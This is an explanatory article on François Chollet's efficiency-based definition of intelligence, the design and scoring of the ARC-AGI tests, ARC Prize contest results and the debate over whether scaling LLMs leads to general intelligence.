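# François Chollet on measuring intelligence: the ARC tests, the limits of scaling, and AI risk

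## How does François Chollet define intelligence?

François Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher who created Keras, a code library for building neural networks, in 2015. The Google executives Jia and Amatriain (2024) wrote in *Farewell and thank you for the continued partnership, Francois Chollet!* that Keras had over two million users when he left the company in November 2024. He then started the AI company Ndea with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, as The Decoder reported in *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. The two also co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on a puzzle test that Chollet designed.

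In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the ARC test, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than how good it already is at tasks such as chess or translation.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, on which developers score their systems. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Pretraining scaling means improving an LLM by using more data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and computing power in its initial training. Test-time adaptation is any method by which a system reasons, searches or retrains itself while working on a problem. Program synthesis is an automatic search for a short program that reproduces the given examples. Chollet recommended it in 2019, and Ndea is now trying to build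 a version in which deep learning guides the search. The 2019 paper hardly discusses LLMs, and its criticism is mainly of game-playing systems.

### Why skill is a poor measure

In the 1970s many researchers thought that chess involved all of human reasoning. People who play it plan, remember, evaluate positions and learn from books, so a machine that played well would presumably have to do those things too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Its builders had learned how to make a chess program, but both the program and what they had learned applied only to chess and similar board games.

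Chollet argues that the inference failed because a machine can have a skill without having the ability to learn it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn a lot of other things. A person's skill is therefore good evidence of a broader ability to learn. Deep Blue's engineers did the learning themselves and wrote the result into the program. In Chollet's view, the finished program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone has written a proof.

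Chollet says developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge, as with Deep Blue, or with training data. A program could store every game situation it has met along with a good move for each, and respond to any new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. It would barely generalize, but if its developers could generate unlimited practice games, they could keep adding situations until it played any video game well. Chollet thought the deep learning of 2019 was close to this. His main example was OpenAI Five, which learned the game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play. It beat top human players, but it could only handle a reduced version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

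People have long complained that critics of AI move the goalposts by deciding, once a machine can do a task, that the task never required intelligence. Chollet replies that this complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product, and that the researchers had the intelligence, not the machine. He also claims that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself one of learning new tasks. He does say what would count as evidence, though his claim looks like a way to avoid ever conceding. In the 2020 *François Chollet* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of a fully self-driving car. Driving well would prove little, since enough data could produce that skill. The amount of new data and human help the same system needed to learn to fly an airliner would show how intelligent it was.

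A fair test has to account for three quantities. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts learning a task. Experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the situations it must handle differ from those it learned from. A classifier that has seen thousands of cat and dog photographs and labels the next one correctly has generalized only a little, while a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen has generalized much more. Chollet wants the situations to be new to the developers as well as the machine, because otherwise the developers can solve the problem beforehand and build the answer into the system.

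### The formula

The formal version begins by splitting the learner from what it produces. The "intelligent system" is the part that learns, for example an algorithm for training neural networks. Its output is a "skill program", for example the finished network that plays one particular game. The system goes through a training phase, and then the skill program faces new situations alone. Here is the definition that Chollet gives for the case where a system has to reach some sufficient level of skill, in lighter notation than his:

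$$I = \operatorname{Avg}_{T} \left( \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} q_C \, \frac{D}{P + E} \right)$$

- $I$ is the intelligence of the system over a *scope*, meaning a chosen set of tasks. $\operatorname{Avg}$ takes the average over every task $T$ in that set.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill at which task $T$ counts as solved, and $\omega_T$ is the value that the evaluator places on solving it.
- $C$ is a curriculum, one possible course of training. The sum runs over all the curricula that get the system to the required skill, and $q_C$ is the probability of each.
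- $D$ is generalization difficulty, $P$ is priors and $E$ is experience. All three depend on the system and the task, and $D$ and $E$ depend on the curriculum as well.

The unit for those last three quantities comes from algorithmic information theory. $H(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the string of bits $s$ on a fixed universal computer. A million zeros have a very short program; a million coin flips almost certainly don't. $H(s_1|s_2)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s_1$ when it gets $s_2$ for free. Write $A$ for the shortest program that solves the task at the required level, $B$ for the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and $U$ for the system before training. Then:

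$$D = \frac{H(A \mid B, U)}{H(A)}$$

$$P = 1 - \frac{H(A \mid U)}{H(A)}$$

Priors are the share of the solution that the untrained system already contains. Difficulty is the share still missing once you have both the untrained system and the best program for the training situations. (Chollet calls this the share "explained", but his fraction gives the unexplained part, and only that reading fits the rest of the argument.) Experience is the sum of how much each new piece of data could have shortened the remaining description of the solution, also divided by $H(A)$. Irrelevant data adds nothing, and neither does repeating what the system has already absorbed. If a slow learner needs a hundred steps where a fast one needs ten, all hundred count toward its experience.

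The shortest program that fits the training situations can fail on later ones, because it leaves out information they may need. Chollet gives a small example with labelled points on a line, where −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The rule "true if above zero" is very short and fits both points, but it mislabels a new point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that kept both old points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right.

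In an example with invented numbers, two systems learn a single task, both are certain to reach the required skill, and all the weights are 1. The difficulty is 0.4 for each. The first has priors of 0.2 and takes in experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1. The second has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.5. They end up equally skilled, but the first used half as much information. If only half of the first system's possible curricula had worked, its score would also drop to 0.5, because the sum leaves out curricula that fail.

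Deep Blue scores close to zero on this measure. The solution is built into it, so its priors are close to 1 and almost nothing is left to generalize to. The giant lookup table also does badly, because its training covers practically every situation it will ever encounter, which again leaves a difficulty near zero.

### Why the yardstick is human

The formula doesn't specify which tasks belong in the scope. Chollet thinks they should be the tasks that matter to humans, partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem. Under this theorem, any two optimization algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems, so an algorithm can beat chance on some problems only if it is suited to those problems in particular. The theorem supports his view less than it seems to, because it gives equal weight to all conceivable problems, while the problems found in our universe are a special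 selection, as Chollet himself points out. Human intelligence could still be universal for the problems in that selection.

Chollet argues that human intelligence is specialized by comparing it to physical fitness. People who sprint well also tend to do well at other sports, so fitness is a useful idea, but even the fittest person alive can't survive on Venus. He thinks evolution shaped the mind for a narrow set of problems, and that it is still highly specialized even though it turned out to be useful for many more. He also has some concrete evidence. People easily find near-optimal routes through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three, and can barely do it in four.

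On this point Chollet disagrees with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers who in 2007 condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also proposed a universal measure which, as Chollet describes it, rates every intelligence on one absolute scale with no special place for humans. He answers that any measure needs a scope, and that the human scope is the only one we can currently assess. A machine with superb abilities outside human concerns would therefore get no credit for them. Chollet accepts this because, he says, such an intelligence could exist and be valuable, but we would have no good way to measure it.

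If humans are the reference, the test has to assume the knowledge that humans are born with and nothing more. For a list he goes to Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology associated with Elizabeth Spelke. It describes four systems:

- objects and elementary physics: things hold together, persist when out of sight, and affect each other by contact;
- agents and goals: some things act on purpose, and do so efficiently;
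- numbers: small quantities that one can compare, add and subtract;
- geometry and space: distance, orientation, inside and outside.

Psychologists haven't settled the list, as Chollet concedes, and Spelke herself has suggested a possible fifth system for social partners. Chollet's puzzles, which ask the test-taker to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, are supposed to need only the four on the list. The ARC Prize foundation's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) follows from the same thinking. On its *ARC-AGI Series* page, the foundation defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans, and rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work.

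### Objections to the definition

The most obvious problem is that nobody can calculate a person's or machine's exact score, because $H$ is uncomputable, meaning that no program can work it out for every string. The computer scientist Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function can even stay within a fixed distance of $H$.

The choice of programming language also matters more than Chollet allows. He notes that switching languages changes $H$ only by a constant, but that constant can be huge, and his definitions divide one such length by another. In Gurevich's example, a difficulty of 1/100 becomes almost 1 in a language where every description is a million bits longer. The ranking of two systems can also flip. Suppose one system leaves 90 bits of the solution unexplained and has used 60 bits of priors and experience, while another leaves 50 and has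 used 40. The first scores higher, 1.5 to 1.25. If every program has to open with 1,000 bits of padding, the fractions become 1,090/60 and 1,050/40, and the second scores higher. Nobody would choose that language, and Gurevich grants that one could in principle fix a sensible one with little built in. The conclusion is that the formalism works as inspiration and that Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on it.

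Chollet more or less agrees in practice. He hopes for a computable approximation, and in the meantime he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, fixing a level of skill, and counting the experience each needs to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the newest version of his test, does something like this by counting the moves a player makes in an unfamiliar game. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had predicted that this scoring would allow the first formal comparison of human and machine learning efficiency. Counting moves measures experience within the game but not priors, and an LLM trained on much of the internet has extensive priors. Chollet's rule in 2019 was that nobody should use such a test on a system with more extensive priors than the test assumes.

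The result also depends on $\omega_T$, the weight given to each task. If one system scores 2 on spatial puzzles and 1 on arithmetic, and another scores the reverse, whoever sets the weights decides which is more intelligent. Chollet explicitly calls these values subjective. He argues that every measure of intelligence contains such a choice and that his at least states it openly. That seems right, but two careful people could still use his formula and disagree.

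A deeper objection is that efficiency may not be what people mean by intelligence. Gurevich accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Gurevich also asked the Turing Award winner Leslie Valiant for an opinion, and Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model was supposed to match. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, offers the counterexample that many studies find children learn better than adults, so on Chollet's definition people would get less intelligent as they grow up. Chen wrongly says that Chollet assumes unlimited data, which the formula penalizes. But the example has some force, because an adult who reaches the same skill as a child from the same experience and more prior knowledge would score lower. Chen also points out that learning curves cross, with one student quicker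 to reach 90% and another quicker after that. The formula can deal with this because it fixes a skill threshold, but changing the threshold may change the ranking, and Chollet calls the threshold subjective too.

Chollet's general answer is that he meant his definition to be a useful target for research, not the one true definition, and that others may be valid for other purposes. This is reasonable, but it limits what he can conclude from a low score. A low score shows that a system did not learn efficiently, but someone with another definition can still call it intelligent. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied several definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems already qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could be certified under a definition based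 on performance but was not under Chollet's.

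## How do the ARC tests work, and what has the prize contest produced?

An ARC task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid (the input) into the second (the output). The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. A grid can have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

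Here is an invented example of an easier task. In the first pair, the input is a black grid with three blue shapes, of two, four and seven cells. The output is the same grid with the seven-cell shape turned red. The rule could be "turn the biggest shape red", but the biggest shape is also the leftmost and the tallest. In the second pair, which has five shapes, the one that turns red is on the right, which rules out leftmost position. In the third, a three-by-three block turns red while a thin bar six cells high stays blue, which rules out height. The new input has four shapes, of three, five, six and eleven cells, so the answer is the same grid with the eleven-cell shape in red.

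A solver needs some Core Knowledge for this: that touching cells of one colour form an object, that an object is still the same object after it changes colour, and that sizes can be compared. Other knowledge doesn't help much. Every task has its own rule, so remembering earlier tasks is of little use, and three examples are far too few to train a neural network in the usual way.

The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some tasks for practice and keeps the test tasks secret so that developers can't build the answers into their systems. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,120 public tasks and 240 hidden ones. The foundation uses half of the hidden tasks, called the semi-private set, to test commercial models. These tasks could leak because the foundation has to send them to the companies' servers. It uses the other half to decide the contest, and those tasks never leave its control.

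Keeping tasks hidden protects the ARC tests less than it used to. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, a developer can now have a model invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on its own reasoning, millions of times over. If the hidden tasks resemble the public ones closely enough, little in them will be new to the model. The foundation believes this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose.

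ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. A task may need several rules in sequence, or use a shape as a symbol whose meaning the solver has to infer. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task.

### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the pairs of grids with turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 post from ARC Prize, describes a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, where the player has to find out by experimenting what the guards are.

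Each game has several levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted the games to be really different from each other, so they asked whether one program could solve two games and be no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This check is a rough practical version of the shortest-program idea in Chollet's 2019 formula.

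The 25 public games are deliberately easier than the 110 hidden ones and lack many of their mechanics. Practice on the public games should therefore help less than it did with the earlier tests.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. This means that each task or game was solved by some people, not that a typical person solves them all.

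For ARC-AGI-2 the foundation tested over 400 people without special training. For ARC-AGI-3 it tested 486 members of the public, in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 each, plus $5 for every game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and a game could go into the test if at least two of them finished all its levels on first sight. So the 100% human score reflects how the games were chosen more than how well people did. A game that eight out of ten people failed could still qualify, although many games had six or more solvers. The foundation also discarded the sessions of people who rushed and made little effort, which seems fair but raises the human results.

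An AI needs more than a finished game to get a good score on ARC-AGI-3. For each level, the foundation divides the human baseline $h$ by the number of moves $a$ that the AI took, and squares the result:

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 moves and the AI takes 20, it scores 25% for that level. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. The second example is from the paper, but it can't occur on the foundation's leaderboard, where a model has to stop after five times the human number of moves, so the lowest possible score for finishing a level is 4%. The 1.15 limits the reward for beating the baseline. The paper's text puts the maximum for a level at 115%, though the printed formula would allow 132%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can take any amount of time to think between them.

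Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An AI that matches the baseline on three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. An AI that finishes the whole game but takes twice as many moves as the baseline on every level scores 25%. The score is therefore a poor guide to how much of a game an AI can play, though it isn't meant to measure that.

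ARC Prize has described the baseline in two ways. In the paper, it ranks everyone who finished a level by their number of moves and takes the "upper-median" player, for example the third-best of four or five. In the September post, it calls the baseline the median among those players. Both rules pick the third player when five finish, but when four finish, the ordinary median falls between the second and third, so the paper's version is slightly easier to match.

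Both versions also leave out everyone who gave up, which matters more. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI employees estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. They were arguing that the official set-up understated the ability of OpenAI's model, so they had some reason to make the human score look modest. But they worked from the foundation's gameplay logs, and we should expect a figure well below 100%, because testers get nothing for a level they don't finish and about half of those who do finish are by definition slower than the baseline. An AI that scores 100% is therefore playing a good deal better than the average tester.

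### The contest up to 2025

The first ARC contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, with $20,000 in prizes. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. Most entrants worked in this style for the next three years. In June 2024 Knoop and Chollet launched the ARC Prize, with more than $1 million on offer and a grand prize for solving 85% of the private tasks.

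Entries run on Kaggle's computers without internet access, which protects the hidden tasks and rules out commercial models that run only on their owners' servers. Winners have to publish their code, and under the *ARC Prize 2025* rules teams had to share it before they saw their final score. The computing limits are tight. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that ARC-AGI-2 entries get four Nvidia L4 chips and twelve hours for all 240 hidden tasks. On the ARC-AGI-3 track, an entry gets one chip and nine hours for the whole set of games, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

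These limits apply only to the final run, so a team can spend as much as it likes on training beforehand. Chollet's formula does not include computing power, so the contest limits a different resource from the ones his definition counts.

In 2024 the best score on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks rose from 33% to over 50%, mainly because of a method called test-time training. A neural network normally stops learning before anyone uses it, but this method continues its training during the test. A team called the ARChitects fine-tuned an LLM to write grids as text, then trained it again on the example pairs of each new task. The model produced several candidate answers, and the system preferred those that the model still rated as likely after the grids were rotated and reflected. This system scored 53.5%. Its network wrote the answer grid directly, whereas Chollet had recommended program synthesis.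 Others stayed closer to his idea. Nguyen and Trinh recount that Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write many Python programs for each task and kept the ones that reproduced the examples. Such a program can still be wrong about the new input, just as "turn the tallest shape red" would have passed the first pair in the puzzle above.

For 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, and the winning score dropped to 24.03%, at a cost of about $0.20 a task. The winning team, NVARC from the chipmaker NVIDIA, also used test-time training on a small model with four billion parameters. But first they trained the model on 3.26 million samples, many of them from puzzles the team had generated. According to NVIDIA, the final models only had to recognize and adapt patterns and did not need a full program search. This looks a lot like what Chollet in 2019 called buying skill with data. The 24% was an advance under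 the contest's rules, but under his definition the millions of practice samples would count heavily against it.

### The jump in 2026

The foundation released the next results on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Four teams passed 85% and shared a $150,000 bonus. Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but that track's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The contest drew 8,466 teams, up from 1,455 the year before.

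The score rose from 24% to 91% in a year on the same computing budget. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but doesn't describe Chen's system. Nguyen and Trinh, who also entered, give a much more specific account of 189 runs. It suggests that much of the gain came from better open models, whose weights anyone can download.

They began with NVARC's model. More training on 1,920 real tasks, plus better scheduling, raised its average score on the semi-private set from 28.96% to 33.06%. They also built 95,993 synthetic tasks from 12,000 different rules, with elaborate checks that no two rules behaved alike, but training on these brought no improvement. NVARC's method of adding practice puzzles seems to have stopped helping, at least for this model.

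Nguyen and Trinh then turned to Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The foundation had measured this model at about 42% on ARC-AGI-2 with no time limit. Twelve hours on the contest hardware allow only about 62,000 tokens (fragments of words) per puzzle, and the model first scored 26.81%. Nguyen and Trinh raised the score to 44.03%, mostly by using the time better. Their system gave every puzzle one long attempt before giving any puzzle a second. After each answer, the model also wrote a Python program for the puzzle's rule, and the system checked the program against the examples. The program produced a second answer, which was usually right if the program passed the check.

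Their best score, 56.67%, came from a larger model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It contains many sub-networks, or "experts", and uses only a few at a time, but all of them take up memory. The team removed over 40% of the experts and used the freed memory to work on more puzzles at once.

So a capable team could more than double NVARC's 2025 score with a downloaded model and careful engineering. The team would still be about 35 points behind Chen, even allowing for the different hidden sets used for the two scores. Commercial models had already reached Chen's range. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Chen's result is new because the system reached that range offline, on four modest chips.

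Other entrants did without large models. Faisal mentions a network of only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their system searches for short programs that explain the examples, starting from hand-written pattern detectors based on Core Knowledge, an approach close to what Chollet proposed in 2019. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with NVARC's solution, it reached 31.53% on Kaggle. Case and Danger conclude that the two approaches work better together than alone. They may be right, but the evidence is weak, because Nguyen and Trinh's runs of NVARC's released model averaged 28.96%, and identical runs typically varied by about two points.

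Progress was even faster on the ARC-AGI-3 track. Tufa Labs won a trial contest in 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games, using trial and error guided by a small network that learned which moves were likely to change the picture. By June 2026 the team had switched to a system called the Duck, in which an open LLM plays by writing and running Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team thinks its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images as well as text, and that hand-crafted tools made it play worse.

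*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* presents another entrant's system, Sarbloh, which first turns the raw grid into objects and spatial relations. It scored 16.53, 13.7 times the Duck's score with the same model on the same type of chip, which would put the Duck at about 1.2. Giving the model some Core Knowledge evidently helped a lot here, though Tufa Labs had a different experience with its own tools. By the November deadline, however, Tufa Labs was far ahead of both scores.

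### Is it only a knack for puzzles?

A sceptic could say that all this measures an aptitude for one class of puzzle, and the contest lends support to that view. NVARC's model only fills in grids, and in 2026 the teams had seven months to prepare for formats they knew. A contest score therefore partly measures the team. For the same reason, the foundation tries to discount any gain from special preparation on its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, whereas the contest awards prize money for such preparation.

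There is also some evidence that models can complete a grid without understanding the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) added five further tests to each ARC-AGI-1 task: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. On the public training tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at a low reasoning setting produced the right grid 89.1% of the time, but it passed all five further tests on only 58.2% of tasks. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 87.6% and 37.6%. Some drop is inevitable, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. Still, a person who understood the rule "turn the biggest shape red" could presumably define it and make up a new example without much trouble.

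The foundation doesn't claim that passing its tests amounts to general intelligence. When a commercial model came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, ARC Prize repeated that this would not be proof of AGI. It said the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. This is reasonable, and the test can still be informative when machines fail at something that ordinary people find easy. But the same reasoning makes those failures weaker evidence about general intelligence, since a low score may show only that a system is bad at this kind of puzzle.

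The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that call for new ideas instead of known ones. That would answer part of the objection, but the test will be harder to score. A grid has one correct answer and a game has a condition for winning, but it isn't obvious how to judge an invention.

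## What do o3 and later models show about his case against scaling?

For years Chollet has said that larger deep-learning models will keep bringing benefits but will not lead to AGI. In June 2024, on the day he and Knoop launched the ARC Prize, he explained why in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*.

### The argument in 2024

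Chollet thinks of an LLM as a huge store of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt calls up the program that fits best, and the model applies it to the new input. His example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. He said LLMs could do this for shifts of three or five, because those are common online, but failed at nine, which is no harder. They had apparently stored particular cases rather than the general method.

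A larger model stores more programs, so it can do more tasks. Chollet thought the usual benchmarks couldn't distinguish this from greater intelligence, since a good enough memory could pass them. Even school maths problems required only a limited number of templates with new numbers filled in.

But no store is large enough, because the world keeps changing and people can face an unlimited range of situations. To solve a really new problem, a person has to build a new program out of pieces of old ones. Chollet believed that the LLMs of 2024 couldn't do this, and that scaling therefore made them more skilful without making them more intelligent. His main evidence was ARC. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, although children can do many of the puzzles and each has a very short solution.

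He also said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, because its success led the big labs to stop publishing their best research and drew almost everyone into working on LLMs.

### Patel's objections

Patel pointed out that people need drill too. Children spend years on algebra exercises, and when they can solve any problem of that kind, we say they have learned algebra. Yet Chollet says an LLM with the same ability has memorized it. Chollet agreed that school is mostly memorization and that reasoning requires knowledge, but he said people can also go beyond what they already know.

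Patel then brought up Google's Gemini 1.5, which had learned from a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Chollet assumed the model had found a suitable template in its training data. It's hard to see what could refute this, because finding the right template for an unfamiliar grammar is much of what people mean by learning a language.

Chollet also conceded that larger models learn from fewer examples, because they have more building blocks to reuse. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that scaling adds no intelligence at all, since he defines intelligence as efficient learning. He could reply that under his definition those building blocks count as priors, and a model scores lower for having them. The definition would then survive, but we still couldn't use it to predict what a larger model will be unable to do.

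The disagreement that mattered most for later events was about test-time adaptation. Patel said that many believers in scaling also thought models needed something like it, but expected it to be a fairly simple addition to a large model. Chollet replied that it was "everything". He cited Jack Cole, whose small LLM had reached about 35% on ARC. Cole had trained it on millions of generated puzzles, but it would have scored only 1–2% without further training on each test puzzle.

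Chollet doubted that any LLM would reach 80% on ARC within a year. He said that if one did, without training designed to anticipate the test, AI would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI.

Days later Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reached about 50% on the public evaluation tasks by having GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs per task. GPT-4o solves very few of these tasks when asked directly. Both sides could cite the result as support. GPT-4o could evidently produce new programs when given thousands of tries, but the search and the checking came from outside the model. This combination is roughly the hybrid that Chollet had recommended.

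### The o3 result

In early December 2024, ARC Prize (2024) wrote that the test had withstood five months of intense scrutiny with $1 million on offer, and called this strong evidence that no solution existed yet. On 20 December, it announced that o3, an unreleased OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, had come close to solving the test.

Chollet reported the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With six samples (separate attempts) per task, o3 scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private tasks, within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit. With 1,024 samples and 172 times the computing power, it scored 87.5%. Chollet had estimated in his interview with Patel that average people would score about 85%. The larger run used about 57 million tokens per task. Based on the price of a later model, ARC Prize now estimates that the smaller run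 cost $26 a task and the larger run $4,560, compared with the roughly $5 a task it had paid people.

OpenAI said it had trained this version on 75% of the public training tasks, which would be 300 of the 400. Chollet had asked for a model that had not prepared for the test. A few hundred published examples are far fewer than the millions of generated puzzles he had worried about, but ARC Prize had no version trained without those examples for comparison, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the examples helped.

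Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and said it could adapt to tasks it had never seen. He didn't think it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, while a second model judged which were promising. On this view, each chain is a program written in ordinary language, and o3 does a form of program synthesis. He saw two weaknesses compared with his own proposal: a computer can't run such a program to check it against the examples, and the system depends on reasoning that human experts have written and labelled.

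He also claimed that the result proved that "architecture is everything", since no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 this far. But Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that o1, the model before o3, was "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers. McAleese said o3 came from scaling up that training. If so, an LLM had passed 80% six months after Chollet doubted that one would do it in a year. Chollet was right that something had to change, but new training and more time to think were enough, without replacing the LLM.

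The model OpenAI released in April 2025 was weaker. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported scores on ARC-AGI-1 of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort the model often failed to return an answer, so it had no usable score. OpenAI said this was a different model, with less computing power at test time and no direct training on ARC.

Chollet had also forecast that o3 might score below 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2, even at high compute. The released model got less than 3%, and the preview got about 4% in a partial test at its lower-compute setting. So he was right that o3's ability didn't carry over to harder puzzles in the same format, but other models soon scored much higher. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family at 92.5% in July.

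### ARC-AGI-3 falls in six months

The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, examined 160 recorded games to find out why. The models often identified what a key did but couldn't work out what it was for. They also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 moves despite misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character, then made no progress on the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes.

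One would expect these mistakes from a system that fetches the nearest familiar pattern, as Chollet had said LLMs do. They became much less common within months. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, up from a previous record of 7.8%. It solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. The Decoder reported that the model had translated the puzzles into algebra and written its own equations for reflections.

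Here are the semi-private scores for some of the main models. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its moves. The "provider adapter" is a harness that uses the model developer's own memory features.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
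| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures in the last three rows are from Faisal's report on the December results. ARC Prize's own list also gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 97.7%, without naming the harness.

### The harness dispute

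After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, OpenAI examined the recorded games and found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history so that the early moves aren't lost. With both on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much text. These two scores can't be compared with those in the table, because the public games are easier.

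ARC Prize replied that it used the same plain set-up for everyone to keep the comparison fair. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet conceded that general settings available to every customer were fair, even if they differed between companies. Testers would have to report those settings along with the cost. He still ruled out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. The foundation now publishes scores from both the plain set-up and the general settings.

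Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed two harnesses. In the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7%, far more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098.

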